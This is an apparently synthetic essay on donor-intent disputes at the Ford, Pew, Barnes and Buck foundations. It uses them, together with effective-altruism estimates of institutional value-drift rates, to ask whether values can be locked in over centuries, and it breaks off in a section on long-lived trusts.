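# The Ford Foundation and other donor-intent disputes as evidence on whether values can be locked in

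## The Ford Foundation and Henry Ford II's resignation letter

The Ford Foundation is a private grant-making foundation in New York with an endowment of about $18 billion. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set it up in Michigan in 1936, and bequests from both men later made it the largest philanthropy in the world. Edsel's eldest son, Henry Ford II, ran it for most of the 1940s and stayed on its board until December 1976. In his resignation letter, he complained that the foundation was neglecting the capitalist system that had funded it. Conservative donors in the United States took his resignation as a warning about what happens to a fortune after its owner gives up control.

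Writers on the long-term future instead use the case to ask whether anyone can keep values in place for centuries if a very rich founder cannot keep a foundation true to the founder's values for forty years.

In philanthropy, *donor intent* means what the giver of a charitable fund wanted it used for, as the giver wrote it down or as others infer it from the giver's life and views. *Value drift* occurs when the aims a person or institution actually pursues gradually move away from the original ones. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists use *value lock-in* to mean a state in which some set of values is very likely to stay in power for an extremely long time. If institutions drift easily, lock-in looks hard to achieve, at least without some new technology such as advanced AI. But the Ford case can support that inference only if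 the founders had values they wanted the foundation to keep, and there is little evidence about whether they did.

### The founders and their motives

Henry Ford was an unlikely man to endow a foundation. In *The Henry Ford*, a dissertation on the family's giving, Kienker (2013) writes that Ford rejected "alms-giving" and thought the Carnegie and Rockefeller endowments put too little emphasis on self-sufficiency and hard work. He preferred to support institutions he controlled, chiefly the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit and the Edison Institute, a museum and historical village in nearby Dearborn.

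Federal estate taxes changed the family's plans. Congress raised the top rate to 45% in 1932, 60% in 1934 and 70% in 1935, according to Financial History (2017), the magazine of the Museum of American Finance. Edsel had watched friends sell controlling stakes in their family firms to pay these taxes. He and the lawyer Clifford Longley devised a plan to divide Ford Motor Company's stock into two classes of equal value per share, with voting rights for only 5% of the shares. The family would keep the voting shares and leave nearly everything else to a charity, free of tax.

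Edsel Ford started the Ford Foundation in 1936 with a gift of $25,000. He died in 1943 and Henry Ford in 1947, and each left 90% of his company stock to the foundation. It ended up with 3,089,908 nonvoting shares, while the family and its interests held all 172,645 voting shares. By Kienker's figures, the heirs would otherwise have owed $321 million in inheritance tax and would have had to sell the company to pay it. The arrangement cut the bill to about $42 million.

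The founders therefore planned the ownership of the car company with great care but took much less trouble over the charity's purpose. Its charter, which the Ford Foundation quotes in its own history, committed the money to "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". Even the historian Martin Morse Wooster, a severe critic of the later foundation, accepts in Philanthropy Daily's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018) that the founders placed no restrictions on it. The best other clue to their wishes is that, while they were alive, family members ran the foundation and it gave mainly in Michigan. Kienker argues that the Fords meant it as a long-term source of money for their own local institutions, above all the Edison Institute, but the charter does not state that purpose.

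### How the family gave up control

Henry Ford II became president of the foundation when his father died in 1943, and of the company in 1945. In 1948, with his grandfather's bequest on its way, he asked H. Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer who chaired the RAND Corporation, to lead a study of what the foundation should do with so much money. Gaither's seven-member committee proposed an international philanthropy that would reduce poverty and promote democratic values, peace and educational opportunity. Its specific suggestions, summarised in Transatlantic Perspectives' *Gaither Report*, included research for policy makers, support for economics and the social sciences, and exchanges to bring foreign scholars and artists to the United States. The trustees approved the recommendations unanimously in 1949, and the foundation still treats the Gaither Report as the source of its mission.

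This was probably the largest change of direction in the foundation's history. The founder's grandson started it, and it turned a Detroit family charity into a national and international body.

He also gave away the family's majority on the board. Wooster dates this to 1948, when Ford signed a document renouncing control, and says Ford and his brother Benson were left with two of the sixteen votes. Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit*, another critical account, puts it in the 1950s. Ford recalled that the board grew after the Gaither Report came out, which would mean 1949 or later. The accounts agree that he acted voluntarily. He explained why in 1952, when he testified to the Cox Committee, a congressional inquiry into foundations, that with sums of this size "it would hardly be right for one family to have the decision" on how to spend them.

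The trustees moved the foundation to New York in 1953 and began loosening its tie to the company a year later. Until then its income had consisted of Ford dividends, which were hard to predict and so made it hard to promise grants, and the trustees decided to sell about a third of the stock. Both they and the New York Stock Exchange held that the shares could not be sold without voting rights, so the family had to give up its exclusive control of the company in return for compensation. The foundation's finance committee met almost twenty times in 1954 to work out terms. Time's *The Ford Family Sells* reported that the deal gave outside investors 60% of the voting rights. The first public sale followed in 1956, and the foundation eventually sold all its Ford stock. Sole family control of the company, the one aim that Henry and Edsel had pursued with real precision, thus lasted about twenty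 years before their heirs negotiated its end.

Ford came to regret at least his part in enlarging the board. "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board", he told an oral-history interviewer in 1973, and he called himself stupid for letting it happen as a young man. He said in the same interview that he had thought the Gaither Report good at the time and still did. Fleishman, in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II’s Foundation Resignation*, quotes the remark about losing control as a classic case of "donor remorse". Fleishman, a Duke University law professor, defends perpetual foundations (funds meant to last forever), so he has a side in the argument. But the remark is Ford's own, made three years before the letter, and in it he blames his handling of the board.

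### The Bundy years

Most of the quarrels that people connect with the resignation date from the presidency of McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser who led the foundation from 1966 to 1979. Bundy made civil rights its first domestic priority. Two sets of grants drew particular anger: one for voter registration in Cleveland, which looked to many like an effort to elect Carl Stokes as mayor, and one to individual members of Robert F. Kennedy's staff after Kennedy's assassination. Bundy later conceded to a New York Times reporter that the foundation had explained both badly (Winfrey 1977, *Mid life crisis at the Ford*). *Why Not Start a Charitable Foundation?*, a critical post on the blog Jane Takes on History, adds a 530-page energy study from 1974 that favoured fuel-economy standards for cars. As head of a car company, Henry Ford II may well have disliked the study,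 though the post cites no complaint from him about it. He did object to the foundation's support for public interest law firms, according to *Ford and the Fords*, by the historian Benjamin Soskis in Inside Philanthropy.

The dispute that affected the family most closely concerned the Henry Ford Hospital. The story comes from *The Fords*, a family history by Peter Collier and David Horowitz, and the foundation's critics have done most to spread it. The hospital served poor patients in Detroit and was short of money after the 1967 riots. Benson Ford asked the foundation for help three times, and Bundy refused. When Henry Ford II took up the request, Bundy answered that hospitals were not part of the programme. Ford's wife Cristina then reminded Bundy that "the old man" had left three billion dollars to the foundation instead of to his children. Robert McNamara, a trustee who then ran the World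 Bank, finally persuaded Bundy, and in 1973 the hospital received $100 million. Bundy called the grant "terminal", meaning no more would follow.

Ford later compared the experience to pulling teeth. Another trustee replied that it should have been that hard, and asked whether any other hospital had ever received so much. Both had a point. By 1973 a hospital that Henry Ford had founded and favoured had no standing claim on the money he left, yet the family could still obtain for this one local hospital as much as the foundation would soon be planning to give away in a year. Kienker also describes a $40 million effort by the foundation and the company's own charitable fund to secure the Edison Institute's future, with grants running from 1969 to 1974.

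The foundation paid out that money shortly before and during a financial crisis. For years it had spent about $10 million a month more than its income, and when the stock market fell, its assets dropped from $3.1 billion to $1.7 billion within a year. The trustees, including Ford, considered closing the foundation. Instead, they cut budgets and staff nearly in half over four years, to $100 million a year in grants and 370 employees. Ford wrote his letter in the middle of these cuts, and some of it is about them.

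### The letter

Ford sent the letter on 11 December 1976, addressed to the board's chairman, Alexander Heard. Each of the other trustees also received it, to the surprise of some. The New York Times put the resignation on its front page on 12 January 1977, so many later accounts date it to 1977. A Detroit newspaper was still reporting in 2003 that Ford had "stormed out" of a board meeting, which Fleishman says never happened.

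Ford wrote in the letter that he took pride in the foundation, but that it had also been a cause of "frustration and sometimes plain irritation", as Time quoted him that January. He thought the public had only a "blurred" idea of it. He also credited it with a "magnificent record of achievement", a phrase that rarely appears in conservative retellings.

Several of his complaints could apply to any large organisation. He wrote that the foundation was still tackling as many problem areas as it had a decade or more earlier, on half the income, and he suspected that it was covering some of them thinly. He also saw signs, especially among the staff, that the foundation was closing itself to outside influence. He called this attitude "not invented here" and wanted the foundation to fight it whenever it appeared.

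In the passage that made the letter famous, Ford argued that the dividends of competitive enterprise made all the foundation's work possible. "In effect, the foundation is a creature of capitalism", he wrote, and he expected the statement to shock many professional staff in philanthropy. He found it "hard to discern recognition of this fact in anything the foundation does", and harder still to find any understanding of it among the institutions that took the foundation's grants, particularly the universities.

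Ford made a mild request in return. He said he was not playing the hard-headed tycoon who thinks every foundation officer is a socialist. He was suggesting only that the system behind the foundation "very probably is worth preserving". Perhaps, he wrote, the trustees and staff should examine their obligations to that system and consider how the foundation might best "strengthen and improve its progenitor".

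In these passages, Henry Ford II did not accuse the trustees of violating the charter or anything his father, Edsel, or his grandfather, Henry, had said they wanted. He argued that people who live off the profits of capitalism owe it some support. A trustee could accept or reject that value judgment without violating the 1936 charter, whose statement of purposes does not mention economic systems. Ford was also an heir complaining about an institution he had done more than anyone to shape, which is one reason writers still dispute whether the case involves drift from donor intent at all.

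The letter changed little inside the foundation. Winfrey found that the staff had discussed it widely without reaching a consensus, and many officers said that if Ford felt so strongly he should have stayed on the board and pushed for changes. Bundy replied with a backhanded compliment, saying that Ford's unique achievement was to have broadened the board so far that it could no longer do only the things that Henry Ford liked. The letter had a much greater effect outside the foundation. The chemicals and munitions magnate John Olin, for example, concluded from it that his own foundation should not outlive the trustees he had picked.

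### After 1976

No member of the family sat on the board for the next four decades, and by 2005 the foundation's grants to organisations in Detroit came to just $698,000 a year. Henry Ford II's son Edsel Ford and Darren Walker, then the foundation's president, wrote in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their estrangement* (2024) that the city's bankruptcy in 2013 brought the family and the foundation back together. In 2019 the trustees elected Henry Ford II's grandson, Henry Ford III, to the board. Lake (2026) reported in *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* that in October 2026 Walker's successor, Heather Gerken, replaced the focus on inequality that Walker had introduced in 2015 with a strategy built around the "preconditions for thriving democracies". The new strategy has seven funding areas, with about $700 million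 in grants expected for 2027.

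## Whether the Ford, Pew, Barnes and Buck cases show drift

Writers on donor intent often discuss the Ford Foundation alongside three other American fortunes, those of the oilman J. Howard Pew, the art collector Albert Barnes and Beryl Buck, a doctor's widow in California. The four donors differed greatly in how much of their intent they wrote down, and "drift" covers several different events. Trustees can change a fund's aims without breaking any instruction, or they can break an instruction and argue, sometimes plausibly, that they still serve its purpose.

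### The argument over Ford

Wooster makes the critics' general case by asking why anyone would set up a foundation that, once the donor and the donor's friends are gone, "supports causes that you oppose". *Henry Ford and the Ford Foundation*, published by the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors, applies the point to Ford. It quotes Henry Ford's 1923 remark that he had no patience with "professional charity". He gave away about a third of his income and thought small gifts to individuals were the most genuine philanthropy. His hospital charged patients part of the cost of their care so that they would not feel they were receiving charity. The foundation's large professional staff, which makes grants around the world for social justice, looks like the opposite of all this. This argument is better than one based on the resignation letter, because it draws on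 what the founder himself did over several decades.

Fleishman replies that it is "logically impossible" to depart from an intent that nobody set down in concrete form. He adds that Henry Ford II started the Gaither study and also took the lead in choosing the foundation's senior officers. Fleishman takes Ford's long stay on the board as a sign that the foundation's achievements mattered more to Ford than his disagreements with it.

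Adam Meyerson, when he was president of the Roundtable, took a middle position by calling the Ford Foundation one of the best examples of "donor neglect". On this view, the founders failed to say what they wanted and set up nothing to protect it. Fleishman takes the phrase as a concession, since trustees cannot violate an intent that the donor neglected to form. The Roundtable's own article also acknowledges that neither Henry nor Edsel Ford left clear directives.

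Wooster replied to Fleishman in Philanthropy Daily, and the Capital Research Center republished the reply. Wooster wrongly attributes the phrase "donor neglect" to Fleishman, who was quoting Meyerson in order to disagree, but his main point is better. Henry Ford's hospital and the Edison Institute received the largest shares of the $37.6 million he gave to charity in his lifetime, and Fleishman ignores the foundation's later reluctance to help the hospital. If donor intent includes what others can infer from a donor's life, "logically impossible" is too strong.

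Henry Ford's gifts show that he wanted a particular hospital to thrive. They do not show that he or Edsel wanted the foundation to defend capitalism, which Henry Ford II complained it had failed to do. The foundation's aims certainly changed, so value drift took place in the plain sense of the term, but no one broke a written instruction. "Donor neglect" describes Henry and Edsel well, but it is a poor description of Henry Ford II, the founders' own heir, who started the largest change.

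### How a charity can escape its donor's terms

Pew, Barnes and Buck did leave instructions. American courts can release a charity from such terms under two main doctrines.

*Cy pres*, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", lets a court redirect a gift to a purpose close to the donor's own. Under the traditional test, as Tait describes it in *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving*, the court must find that a valid charitable trust exists, that its purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable, and that the donor had a general wish to benefit charity beyond the particular gift. One court applied the doctrine to a fund for settlers travelling west through St Louis, once there were none left to help.

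*Deviation* lets a court change how trustees run a trust while keeping its purpose. Under the Pennsylvania rule, which Goldman quotes in *Just What the Doctor Ordered*, trustees may depart from a term if obeying it is impossible or illegal, or if, because of circumstances the donor did not foresee, obeying it would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes. Much therefore depends on what counts as the purpose, since a gallery's address might be part of it or a detail of administration.

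Someone must also have *standing*, the right to take part in the case. The donor is usually dead, and in Pennsylvania only the trustees, the state attorney general and people with a special interest in the trust can take part. Goldman argues that this favours change. The trustees ask for it, the court tends to presume that they speak for the donor, and often nobody with standing opposes it.

### Pew

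The Pew Charitable Trusts describes itself as the sole beneficiary of seven funds that two sons and two daughters of Sun Oil's founder set up between 1948 and 1979. Most had vague charters, according to InfluenceWatch, a critical website run by the Capital Research Center. But the J. Howard Pew Freedom Trust, created in 1957, had a specific mandate, which Philanthropy Roundtable's *J. Howard Pew* reproduces. The trust was to acquaint Americans with "the evils of bureaucracy" and "the values of a free market", warn them about socialism, and promote "the interdependence of Christianity and freedom".

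J. Howard Pew stated his political values more plainly than the other three donors. But his mandate for the Freedom Trust names no grantees and gives no test for whether a grant serves the mandate. It also covered only a small part of the family's giving. When Pew died in 1971, nearly all of his remaining $100 million went to the Freedom Trust, while the other Pew funds held about $900 million.

The Glenmede Trust Company, which the family owned and directed, was trustee of all the funds and so decided what the mandate required. The Roundtable says the trustees followed it exactly for a few years and began to depart from it in 1977. If so, the change began while Pew's relatives were in charge.

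The change at the Pew trusts sped up after 1986, when a new president, Thomas Langfitt, replaced nearly all the staff and hired Rebecca Rimel, who later succeeded him. Under Rimel the trusts paid for environmental campaigns, including some for limits on oil drilling. In a 1995 count for the Capital Research Center, reported by InfluenceWatch, Robert Lerner and Althea Nagai found that the trusts gave $2.4 million to conservative organisations in 1981, nothing in 1993 and $150,000 in 1994, when liberal groups received forty times as much. Both the figures and the categories come from a critic. Even so, a fall to zero is very hard to reconcile with the Freedom Trust's mandate, wherever one draws the line between conservative groups and others.

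The evidence of drift is weaker for the rest of the Pew money. Pew's own history lists cancer research, the Red Cross and historically Black colleges among the early priorities, and a fund with a vague charter can support both those causes and environmental ones. J. Howard Pew's views did influence more than his own trust. The encyclopedia entry *Pew Memorial Trust* calls him the most active voice in the largest fund's early years. But he had that influence as a trustee, and the fund's terms did not require it to follow his views.

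Pew's leaders have defended the record in general terms. The Roundtable quotes one head of the organisation as saying that the board follows J. Howard Pew's tradition "by having strong convictions", and that nobody really knows how his views would have developed. In its magazine, The Pew Charitable Trusts (2008) credited the founders with "hopes, values and an entrepreneurial spirit" that still guide its work. Almost any programme could fit those descriptions, but the Freedom Trust's mandate required particular convictions.

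Conservative writers objected, and so did at least one relative, whose calls went unreturned when she sought a grant for a community her grandmother had founded. Neither the Roundtable nor InfluenceWatch mentions a court challenge. In 2003 the Internal Revenue Service let Pew convert from seven private foundations into one public charity. InfluenceWatch says this abolished the Freedom Trust and its restrictions, but that is hard to reconcile with Pew's own account, which still refers to seven individual funds.

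### Barnes

Albert Barnes made his money from Argyrol, an antiseptic, and spent much of it on paintings by Renoir, Cézanne, Matisse and others. In 1922 he put them in a foundation in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, that would teach his own method of looking at art. ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes Shaken Foundation* (2023) quotes the trust deed, under which no picture could "ever be loaned, sold or otherwise disposed of" after his death unless it had decayed. According to Abbinante's *Protecting "Donor Intent" in Charitable Foundations*, the deed also required the paintings to stay "in exactly the places" where they hung when he died, banned new buildings and society functions, limited the endowment to low-yielding government securities, and declared several of its own articles unamendable.

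Barnes took much less care in choosing who would apply his rules than in writing them. He left control to his wife and then to a board of five. Lincoln University, a small historically Black university in Pennsylvania, would nominate four of the five members. He seems to have begun dealing with Lincoln only in 1950, the year before he died.

The $6 million endowment did not last. Eisenstein's *Keeping Charity in Charitable Trust Law* cites a list of twenty-two lawsuits and a forecast deficit of more than $2 million a year. Goldman blames the litigation and Barnes's own limits on investment, so some of the rules Barnes wrote to preserve the foundation helped to bankrupt it.

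In 2002 Pew and another Philadelphia funder, the Lenfest Foundation, committed $80 million and offered to help raise the total to $150 million. The Annenberg Foundation later joined them. They required the collection to move to central Philadelphia and the board to grow to fifteen, with Lincoln still naming only four. Lincoln opposed the offer, but the Barnes trustees asked the court to approve it. Goldman thinks the trustees would probably never have asked to move the collection if the money had not depended on it. Pew, which critics accuse of abandoning its own donor's wishes, therefore helped finance a departure from Barnes's wishes.

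Judge Stanley Ott of the Montgomery County Orphans' Court, which oversees charitable trusts, ruled in two stages. In January 2004 he approved the larger board as an administrative matter but did not yet approve the move. He wanted proof that the move was "the least drastic deviation" that would stabilise the foundation, and told the trustees to determine whether they could raise $50 million by selling a country estate or art kept outside the gallery. He also rebuked the Attorney General's office, writing that it alone had the authority to demand information about alternatives but had "merely sat as second chair to counsel for The Foundation".

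After six days of hearings, Ott allowed the move that December because he saw "no viable alternative" (quoted in *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2005). The approved plan would recreate the Merion galleries inside a larger building in the city, so "exactly the places" now meant the pictures' positions relative to one another. Ott still doubted the fundraising forecasts, and he recalled that the foundation had recently insisted it would never try to move the gallery.

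Supporters could say that the purpose had survived and only the means had changed. In a joint statement with the other two funders, The Pew Charitable Trusts (2004) welcomed the ruling as a victory for access to art education. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Importance of Place* (2006) cites Barnes's own promise of free access for "the plain people", meaning those who lived by daily toil. This argument is serious because a bankrupt foundation would have taught nobody. Goldman says he wanted the move, but he still concludes that Barnes clearly meant the collection to stay in Merion. He also thinks that Pennsylvania courts now allow any change that furthers the trust's purposes, which is a looser rule than the one on the books.

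Opponents had little chance to test the financial case. Ott let a group of students argue against the petition but gave them no right to appeal. In 2008 he ruled that neither a citizens' group nor the county had standing to reopen the case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move* (2008). He again declined to revisit it in 2011. An opinion piece in Broad Street Review argues that the county's proposals would have made the foundation solvent in Merion, but Ott never heard them. The galleries moved in 2012. In July 2023 the court also relaxed the ban on loans and let the foundation move works within the building for temporary exhibitions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023).

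### Buck

Beryl Buck's will was far simpler. It left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin County, north of San Francisco, and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county". These purposes were very broad, but all five wills she made between 1961 and 1973 limited them to Marin.

*The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) traces the value of Beryl Buck's main asset, 69,156 shares in Belridge Oil. When she died in 1975, the shares traded at around $100 each, and the tax authorities later accepted a value of about $170. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, which made the holding worth $253 million. By early 1987 the trust had about $450 million to spend on 227,000 people in the second-richest county in the United States.

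The San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation serving five counties including Marin, distributed the income. It knew about the rise in value when it accepted the money. Its rules gave it a *variance power* to change a donor's purposes without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. In January 1984 four committee members voted for spending outside Marin, two voted against and one abstained. The majority went to court instead and asked for *cy pres*.

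The foundation argued in its petition that the size of the fund, Marin's wealth and the greater needs of its neighbours made the restriction "impracticable" and inefficient. It did not claim that Marin had run out of needs, and a year earlier its own director had written that worthwhile requests from the county exceeded the available income. John Simon, a Yale law professor, gave the best argument for the foundation. He wrote that large foundations normally serve areas in rough proportion to their size, and that the gift Buck actually made was so out of line with this that one should ask whether she would have wanted to share it.

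The state Attorney General, Marin County, a council of local charities and the trust's two investment trustees all fought the foundation's petition. One of the trustees, John Elliott Cook, had drafted Buck's will and been her neighbour for decades. Supporters of the change included forty-six objectors represented by a public-interest law firm.

The trial began in February 1986. Judge Homer Thompson refused to hear evidence about needs in other counties, and the foundation's staff had to testify that their own grants in Marin had been inefficient, which enraged the charities that had received those grants. In July the foundation dropped its petition and resigned as trustee. The forty-six objectors continued the case, so Thompson still had to rule, and in August he refused to change the will. He found that Buck had meant the money for Marin "irrespective of its value", and that inefficiency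 did not amount to impracticability. The trust paid over $12 million in legal fees, and a new foundation in Marin took over the grants.

The restriction therefore held, but it limited the spending less than it seemed to. Dale notes that the money had to be spent in Marin but could benefit people elsewhere, and one of the large projects the court chose in 1987 was a centre on ageing. Tait describes how anger at the case later helped persuade the drafters of a model trust code to add "wasteful" to the grounds for *cy pres* in 2000. In states that have adopted the code, trustees of a similar fund could argue that its restriction was wasteful, an argument that was not open to the San Francisco Foundation. They would still have to show more than that the money could be better used.

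### Precision or control

| Case | Written instructions | Who applied them | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Public welfare, with no restrictions | Trustees, mostly from outside the family by the 1950s | Henry Ford II, conservative writers | Aims changed and no written term was broken |
| Pew | Explicit free-market aims in one trust, vague charters in most others | A family-owned trust company | Conservative writers, a relative | Grants to conservative groups almost disappeared |
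| Barnes | Detailed rules on place, display, loans and money | Trustees, subject to a court | Lincoln University, students, residents, the county | The court allowed the move and later loans |
| Buck | Broad purposes in one county | A community foundation, subject to a court | The Attorney General, the county, co-trustees | The money stayed in Marin |

The precision of the donors' instructions does not explain these outcomes. Barnes left pages of rules, but the most important one was still set aside, and one short phrase was enough to protect Buck's gift.

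Control over interpretation explains the outcomes better. In the Pew, Barnes and Buck cases, the people in charge of the money came to want something other than what the donor had written. Pew's trustees could act on their own reading. The Barnes trustees needed a judge's permission, but the Attorney General took their side and most opponents could not get a proper hearing. In Buck, the foundation needed unanimity and did not have it, and the Attorney General and the co-trustees were entitled and willing to resist. Buck's restriction seems to have been protected because no single body could decide what it meant. Leaving the decision to the donor's family was not enough in the Ford and Pew cases.

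The foundations' finances are a rival explanation for the different outcomes. Barnes's foundation was running out of money, while Buck's had more than it could readily use, and courts excuse trustees from terms that threaten a charity's survival much more readily than from terms that are merely inefficient. Thompson rejected the change in the Buck case even after the foundation had given up seeking it, which suggests that the legal test mattered as well as the strength of the opposition. Ott might have approved the Barnes move even if the Attorney General had opposed it. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of finances from that of opposition.

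The four cases are also a poor sample, because they all became famous through disputes. A foundation that quietly follows its founder's wishes produces no lawsuit or angry letter, and neither does one that drifts after everyone who knew the founder has died. Fleishman says that many of the largest and most admired American foundations show no departure from donor intent, while Wooster holds that people who never knew the founder capture nearly all perpetual foundations. Settling either claim would require a count that includes the foundations nobody argued about.

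## How fast institutions lose their founders' values

No count includes the foundations that had no donor-intent disputes, so writers have had to guess how long an institution keeps serving its founders' aims. Their guesses range from about ten years to about two hundred, a difference that matters to anyone considering leaving money to the distant future.

### Donors who expected the worst

In *How to get your values violated*, a 2007 post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founder Holden Karnofsky responded to a news story in which critics accused a foundation of betraying its original funders. He thought the funders had violated their own values as soon as they gave the money to an organization meant to exist forever. "They may as well have thrown it into a lake", he wrote. He argued that the world changes too fast, and people differ too much, for a foundation's third generation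 of staff to have "any more in common with you than your dentist". He advised donors to give the money away themselves.

Karnofsky called this common sense and offered no data. He also argued that a foundation that has drifted may end up working directly against what its donor believed, because foundations often pay for political advocacy, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. Later calculations tend to leave out this possibility, which would be worse for the donor than wasting the money.

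This literature mostly mentions the Ford Foundation in passing. Hoeijmakers (2020), in *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, asked members of the effective altruism movement for examples of long-lived funds. A forum user called Larks replied, "I seem to recall the Ford Foundation having suffered such severe value drift" that the family "basically disowned it". Larks could not find a reference and warned that the comment was less well cited than usual. Another user, Linch, suggested a New Yorker profile of the foundation and quoted a passage saying that it was "not exactly generosity" that inspired the Fords' gift and describing the tax bill they avoided. This gives little support to the idea that the Fords had a charitable vision for later trustees to betray. The family did become estranged from the foundation, but neither user addressed what Henry or Edsel Ford had asked for. Larks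 offered a half-remembered anecdote for someone else to follow up, and it cannot support a general claim about institutions.

The same passage mentions John Olin, who ruled out a perpetual foundation because he feared a left-wing takeover like the one he saw at Ford. A foundation that must give away all its money by a set time and then close is called a *spend-down* foundation. The deadline leaves less time for drift, but the donor gives up whatever the money might have done later. Fortune (2025) reports that spend-down foundations are becoming more common, in a departure from the Carnegie, Rockefeller and Ford model. But it attributes the trend to donors from the business world who are eager to get things done, so the trend is weak evidence that donors in general share Olin's fear.

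### MacAskill and the hundred-year fund

*Patient philanthropy* means investing charitable money for decades or centuries to give more, or give better, later. The philosopher William MacAskill defended the idea in 2019, in the discussion under his essay "Are we living at the most influential time in history?". Suppose a donor expects the opportunities to do good in a hundred years to be as good as today's. If the money earns at least 2% a year and the yearly chance of losing it is below 2%, waiting does more good on average. MacAskill thought the yearly chance of loss was below 2%, at least for small sums. He accepted that larger sums would attract more attempts at seizure and run into diminishing returns.

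One commenter was surprised that MacAskill treated seizure as the main danger, and thought it was harder to build an institution whose values would stay acceptable for a century. The commenter gave three kinds of evidence, each more relevant but less precise than the one before. Limited data on individuals suggested that, over five years, people lost their values at a rate of 11% a year in one group and 18% in another. The commenter's intuition was that charities with clear founding values kept them for roughly a decade on average after the founders left. The commenter, who was not a historian, also had a vague impression that very few of the historical institutions that had treated some values as non-negotiable, such as religious ones, held the same values a hundred years later.

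MacAskill answered that he had meant "lost" to include harmful drift, and that some donors could do better than typical foundations. They could write precise values into the fund's constitution, such as classical utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. He contrasted this with Benjamin Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia, which were meant for loans to young tradesmen who had finished their apprenticeships, a purpose tied to the working life of Franklin's time. Donors could also choose their successors with great care, and those successors would do the same. Finally, they could spread the money across many countries and many people who shared their values.

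The commenter replied that MacAskill was predicting a lower rate of drift than any mission-driven institution had yet achieved. Donors might achieve it, but they would need to do something different from earlier founders, and religious groups had already tried explicit creeds and planned successions. Donors would have to cut drift to about a tenth of the historical rate. The commenter thought this unlikely but not implausible, and found the idea of a utilitarian constitution interesting.

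Another participant suggested that "do the most good" might last as well as "maximise profits" has lasted in business. The commenter replied that a company that spends a few years on something else tends to return to profits because its owners still have a reason to want them, whereas nobody has a similar private interest in pulling a charity back to impartial concern for everyone. Having less to correct them explains a good deal about why charities drift.

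The Barnes and Buck cases suggest that MacAskill put too much hope in precision. Classical utilitarianism is a precise theory, but a charter based on it would rule out very few grants. Trustees could defend almost any programme as the best way to increase well-being, much as the Ford Foundation's trustees could defend theirs under "the public welfare". The Buck case gives more support to MacAskill's third suggestion, although it involved several bodies sharing control of one fund, and MacAskill had separate funds in mind.

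The commenter also said the problem would become fairly simple if a technology made permanent lock-in possible. But that would probably be a time to spend heavily, so donors would have the least reason to save money for the future just when they could do so most safely.

### What the rates imply over a century

An *annual drift rate* is the chance per year that a fund stops serving its founder's aims. If this rate stays at d and a fund that has drifted never returns, the chance that it still serves those aims after t years is (1 − d)^t. If investments grow at a rate r after inflation, each dollar becomes (1 + r)^t dollars. Multiplying this amount by the chance that the fund hasn't drifted gives the expected money still serving the founder's aims, per dollar invested. At 5% a year, a dollar grows to about $131.50 in a century.

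The lowest rate in the debate comes from Philip Trammell, an economics researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute who has helped develop the case for patient philanthropy. In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he had taken a "cursory look" at institutions of the past thousand years that had aimed to last and had fairly well-defined values. His "very tentative" estimate for drift and expropriation combined was 0.5% a year, or a lifespan of about 200 years.

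| Annual drift rate | Origin of the figure | Chance of fidelity after 100 years | Expected faithful money per dollar invested at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Trammell's tentative estimate | 61% | $80 |
| 1% | An example MacAskill used | 37% | $48 |
| 2% | The ceiling in MacAskill's argument | 13% | $17 |
| 10% | Roughly what an average of ten years implies | 0.003% | $0.0035 |

These rates are illustrations and guesses. Trammell said he had no statistics on drift, and he left out family trusts, which he thought had done badly. He also counted the Rockefeller Foundation among institutions "from a few hundred years ago", although it was founded in 1913.

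Michael Dickens's *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (2020) also gives a rate of 0.5% for institutions, but it relies on Trammell's interview, so it is not independent support. The essay's other evidence is an estimate that nations cease to exist at about the same rate. A nation or a church can last for centuries while its values change almost completely, so survival rates understate how fast values drift. Dickens knew of no detailed study of how often institutions fail.

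Dickens uses surveys of effective altruists to estimate that value drift among individuals is around 10% a year. In one poll, 45% of a person's contacts in the movement were still committed after five years. An institution can replace people who lose interest, so its rate could be much lower, but the replacements may also bring new values.

At a 5% return, the expected amount of money still serving the founder's values grows as long as the drift rate stays below about 4.8% a year. A donor who believed the rate was 1% would think the fund more likely than not to drift within a century, but could still sensibly invest because the fund would be so large if it stayed faithful. Patient philanthropy can therefore be worthwhile even if most institutions lose their founders' values, but value lock-in cannot rely on compound interest in this way because it requires the values themselves to persist.

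Trammell argues that uncertainty about the rate favours waiting. If a donor thinks annual drift rates of 0.5% and 10% are equally likely, the expected amount still serving the donor's values after a century is about $40 per dollar, nearly all of it from the case where drift is slow. If the donor knew that the rate was 5.25%, the average of the two, the expected amount would be about 60 cents. The reasoning is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on how much weight the donor gives the most optimistic guess, which was based on a cursory look.

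The table also values drifted money at zero, which may be too high given Karnofsky's point about advocacy. With drift at 2%, about $17 of the expected $131.50 is still faithful to the founder's values and about $114 is not. If each drifted dollar did a little more than 15 cents' worth of harm by the founder's standards, the harm would cancel all the good done by the faithful money.

### Temples, waqfs and shared disasters

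The essayist Gwern drew a much bleaker conclusion from history in an online discussion of trusts meant to last 12,000 years. Gwern began with an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century, or about 4.5% a year. At that rate, an organisation has a one in 10^240 chance of surviving 120 centuries.

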